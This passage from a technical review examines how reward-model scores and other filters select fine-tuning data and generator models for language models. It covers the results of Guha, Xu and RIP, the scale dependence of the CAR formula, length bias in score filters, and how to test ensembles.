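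Patel and colleagues conclude that filtering improves results overall. On both corpora, the filtered model beat every rival method more often than the unfiltered model did. But on the smaller corpus, it lost to the unfiltered model when the two were compared directly, so the evidence for a benefit is much stronger on the larger corpus.

### Answer filters for reasoning data

Guha and colleagues tested answer filters with both kinds of control. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote 63,200 answers. The researchers applied each filter, sampled 31,600 of the remaining answers and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. None of the filters used a reward model. These are the main results for mathematics questions:

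| Filter | Answers | Average of eight tests | Mathematics tests | Code tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63,200 | 41.9 | 65.6 | 15.2 |
| Random half | 31,600 | 41.6 | 64.8 | 14.9 |
| Shortest answers | 31,600 | 41.1 | 63.7 | 14.8 |
| No answers in other languages | 31,600 | 41.1 | 63.1 | 14.2 |
| Answers that a GPT model accepted | 31,600 | 40.0 | 61.4 | 13.1 |
| No long paragraphs | 31,600 | 38.0 | 64.5 | 5.7 |

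No filter beat random selection. Keeping only the answers that a GPT model judged correct lowered the average score by 1.6 points, about two and a half standard errors. Most of the drop was on the mathematics tests, where this filter should have helped. This may be because hard questions have more wrong answers, so removing wrong answers leaves a larger share of easy questions.

The best filter for code was a simple text classifier trained to tell DeepSeek-R1's answers from GPT-4o-mini's, and the best for science was keeping the eight longest answers to each question. But in every subject, training on all the answers did about as well as any filter, so the researchers saw no reason to discard data.

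These results show that a sensible criterion can pick training data that is no better than a random sample, though they don't show that a reward model would also fail. Randomly discarding half the mathematics data lowered performance by only 0.3 points, so a filter that found better answers would have had only a small loss to make up for.

### Predicting which generator teaches best

A developer can also use reward scores to choose which language model should write the training responses. Xu and colleagues tested this with 20 generator models, from Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Nineteen answered the same 100,000 instructions from Magpie. The researchers fine-tuned five small base models on each generator's answers and ranked the generators by how well the fine-tuned models did on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Then they checked how well various measures of the answers predicted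 this ranking.

All 19 generators answered the same prompts, so prompt offsets cannot affect the ranking. The table gives rank correlations between each measure and the actual results:

| Measure | Average for five base models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM score | 0.57 | 0.45 to 0.66 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B score | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.89 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B score | 0.87 | 0.75 to 0.94 |
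| Length of answers | 0.59 | 0.54 to 0.63 |
| Instruction-following difficulty | 0.84 | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| Compatibility-adjusted reward | 0.89 | 0.81 to 0.94 |

The choice of reward model matters a great deal. ArmoRM predicted the ranking slightly less well than answer length did, while the larger Skywork model predicted it well. Instruction-following difficulty needs no reward model. It measures how unlikely the answers are under the base model given the instruction, relative to how unlikely they are without it.

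Xu and colleagues emphasise that the scores often fail to identify the best teacher model. Within most model families, average reward rises with the generator's size, but Gemma-2-9b-it taught almost all the base models better than Gemma-2-27b-it did, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct did better than the 405-billion-parameter version. They suggest that a small model learns less from answers that don't suit it, as a schoolchild might from a university textbook.

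Their compatibility-adjusted reward lowers a dataset's average score $r$ when the base model finds the answers hard to predict:

$$\text{CAR}=\frac{r}{1+\beta L}$$

Here $L$ is the base model's average loss on the answers before training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\beta=3$ and scores from the larger Skywork model, CAR had an average correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the unadjusted scores. Most of this gain came from one base model, Qwen2.5-3B, and the adjustment made the prediction slightly worse for Llama 3.2 3B. With only 19 generators, a correlation of 0.87 has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.7 to 0.95, and the five base models aren't independent tests because they were all trained on the same answers.

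The formula also depends on the zero point of the scores, which Bradley-Terry training leaves arbitrary. Suppose dataset A has an average score of 10 and a loss of 1, and dataset B has an average score of 8 and a loss of 0.8. CAR is 2.50 for A and 2.35 for B, so A ranks higher. Adding 10 to every score reverses the order, with CAR at 5.00 for A and 5.29 for B. If the average scores are negative, a higher loss raises CAR instead of lowering it. A developer who wants to use CAR has to fix the zero point first, for example with a reference dataset.

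So the study supports using strong reward models to choose a generator more strongly than its title suggests. But two features of the design probably raised the correlations. The generators differed widely in ability, which makes them easier to rank than a shortlist of good ones. GPT models also judged the chat evaluations, and the larger Skywork model probably learned partly from GPT-4's judgements, as an earlier section explained.

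Scores that predict well which generator to use may not identify the best answers from a single generator. When Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B on answers to a more varied set of instructions, its average score ranged from 5.7 when GPT-4 wrote the answers to 16.2 when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did. Choosing the best of five answers from Gemma-2-9b-it raised the same model's score by only 0.2.

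### Scores as a filter on prompts

A low score may also mean that the prompt is bad. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, assume that poor prompts lead to low-quality responses that vary a lot. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), therefore filters prompts using the quality of the rejected response in a preference pair and the score gap between it and the chosen response. They report that filtering improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 9.4 percent and its Arena-Hard score by 8.7 percent, compared with training on unfiltered data.

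*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) applies the method to preference pairs built from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, with scores from the reward model Athene-RM-8B. A pair has to pass three tests:

1. The rejected response is long, with a minimum length of 1,878, because unclear prompts tend to produce short answers.
2. The rejected response scores at least −1.
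3. The chosen response scores at most 1 point higher than the rejected one.

On a Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 1 point means people would prefer the chosen response 73 percent of the time. RIP's filter therefore removes the pairs that the reward model ranks with the most confidence, which Lin and colleagues' filter kept. Both choices can make sense, because a wide gap helped Lin and colleagues find reliable human labels, while RIP uses it as a sign that a prompt was ambiguous.

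The prompt offset cancels out of the score gap but affects the second test. With an offset of 3 points, a rejected response that would otherwise score −3 scores 0 and passes the minimum of −1. The test can therefore favour kinds of prompt that the reward model happens to score highly. The length test has a more obvious bias, since it removes clear questions that need only a short answer.

A later test on human preference data found no benefit. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares training on HelpSteer3 with training on a version filtered in the style of RIP. After DPO, the filtered version gave a lower average over two groups of benchmarks, by 1.08 points for a Llama model and 0.67 for a Qwen model, and scores fell slightly in both groups for both models. A filter based on whether the recorded preferences were coherent raised the averages by 0.72 and 0.37.

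The differences are small, and the smaller filtered dataset may account for some of the loss. The researchers' explanation is that a high reward gap doesn't guarantee a good training signal. That would be a strange criticism of a filter that removes wide gaps, so their filter may have worked differently from the one used on WildChat.

In Guha and colleagues' experiments, choosing questions helped much more than choosing answers. The best method for code was to keep the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest. For mathematics and science, it was to keep the questions to which a language model gave the longest answers. The best methods improved on random selection by about 4 percent for mathematics and 6 percent for code. The source of the questions mattered even more, with a gap of 17 points between the best and worst sources for code.

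Keeping hard questions is almost the opposite of keeping prompts on which even the rejected response scores well. Chat and mathematics data may need different filters, because a chat prompt with poor answers may be unclear, while a mathematics question with many wrong answers may be particularly useful for training the model.

### Why higher scores may not mean better training

Filtering can reduce the variety of answers in training data. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which describes training data for reasoning about images and text, reports that filtering by difficulty and filtering by length each lowered performance, and attributes this to the loss of variety in the answers. The developers kept all 583,000 examples. Xu and colleagues found that sampling answers with more randomness improved the trained models, and also suggest variety as the reason. Both explanations are hypotheses, and neither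 the filters nor the sampling method used reward scores.

Question variety seems less important, at least for reasoning. Guha and colleagues found that about 2,000 science questions with 16 answers each trained a model as well as 31,600 questions with one answer each. Mixing code questions from 16 sources gave an average of 36.4, compared with 41.3 for the best two sources, so adding variety doesn't help if it brings in worse questions.

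Score filters can also select for length and style. Suppose that a reward model's score is the sum of true quality, half a point for each standard deviation of extra length, and an individual error, where quality and the individual error each have a standard deviation of 1. Quality and length are unrelated. Keeping the top 30 percent then has these effects:

| Scorer | Gain in quality, in standard deviations | Gain in length, in standard deviations |
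|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Mean of four, same length bias | 0.95 | 0.47 |

Averaging reduces only the errors specific to each reward model, so it improves the filter's ability to find good responses and long ones equally. An ensemble could therefore make a developer's dataset both better and wordier.

Filtering answers by style can have large side effects. When Guha and colleagues removed mathematics answers with long paragraphs from the training data, the trained model's average on code tests fell from 14.9 to 5.7, although its mathematics results hardly changed. Filtering with a reward model that strongly penalises long paragraphs might do similar damage, and a developer who tested only mathematics would miss it.

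High-scoring answers may be a poor fit for the model in training. The evidence comes mostly from comparisons between generators. Guha and colleagues got better results from training on QwQ-32B's answers than on DeepSeek-R1's, by 1.9 points for code and 2.6 for mathematics, even though DeepSeek-R1 does better on the target tests overall. Xu and colleagues found that several base models learned most from generators in their own family. But these generators also differ in style, length and many other ways besides fit. The small benefit of CAR over a good reward model's plain scores suggests that fit, as measured by the base model's loss, explains only part of the difference.

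Finally, filtering out low-scoring answers can also remove useful prompts. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes a method for learning from noisy preferences, gives the example of a prompt meant to reduce a model's bias about occupations. If the preference label on its responses is wrong, a filter may remove the only example that addresses this bias. The paper argues that this can happen but does not measure it. The IFEval example in the section on selecting across prompts is a more concrete example of the risk. Keeping a fixed number of responses per prompt avoids this problem but also keeps prompts whose responses are all bad.

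### Testing an ensemble against its best member

None of these trials compares data selected by an ensemble with the same amount of data selected by its best member. The closest comparisons used preference pairs. In one, averaging four reward models did worse than using the one with the best benchmark score. In another, keeping only the pairs on which two models agreed did about as well as using either model's full set of labels. Preference training also uses the rejected response, so these results may not carry over to supervised fine-tuning.

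Xu and colleagues' data would allow a first test of an ensemble without new training. They scored every generator's answers with three reward models but used each model's scores separately. Averaging the three scores on a common scale and comparing the result with the known ranking would show whether the ensemble can exceed the larger Skywork model's correlation of 0.87. With equal weights, ArmoRM could easily bring the ensemble's correlation below that figure.

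A test of selected responses would need more work because the difference is likely to be small. On AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, the win rate between two equally good models has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the true win rate is at least about 55 percent. Detecting a true win rate of 52 percent with the same probability would take around 4,900 prompts, before allowing for chance differences between training runs. A preliminary test in *Poolwise* found no difference between models trained on two different selections of preference data, possibly for the same reason.

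The selections will also overlap, since an ensemble and its best member agree on many responses. Training only on the responses that one keeps and the other drops would make the difference between the selections larger. Training on a random set of the same size would show whether either selection is better than choosing at random.
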